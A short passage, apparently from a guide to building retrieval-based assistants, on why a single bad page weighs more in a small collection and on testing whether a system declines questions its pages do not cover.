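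One bad page matters more in a small collection, since there may be no other page that contradicts it. Filtering the model's training data offers little protection against such a page, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their biology models.

The system should decline to answer when its pages don't cover a question. A vaccine assistant that replies that it has no information about a new rumour is safer than one that searches the open web. Testers should include questions the collection can't answer and count how often the system answers them anyway.
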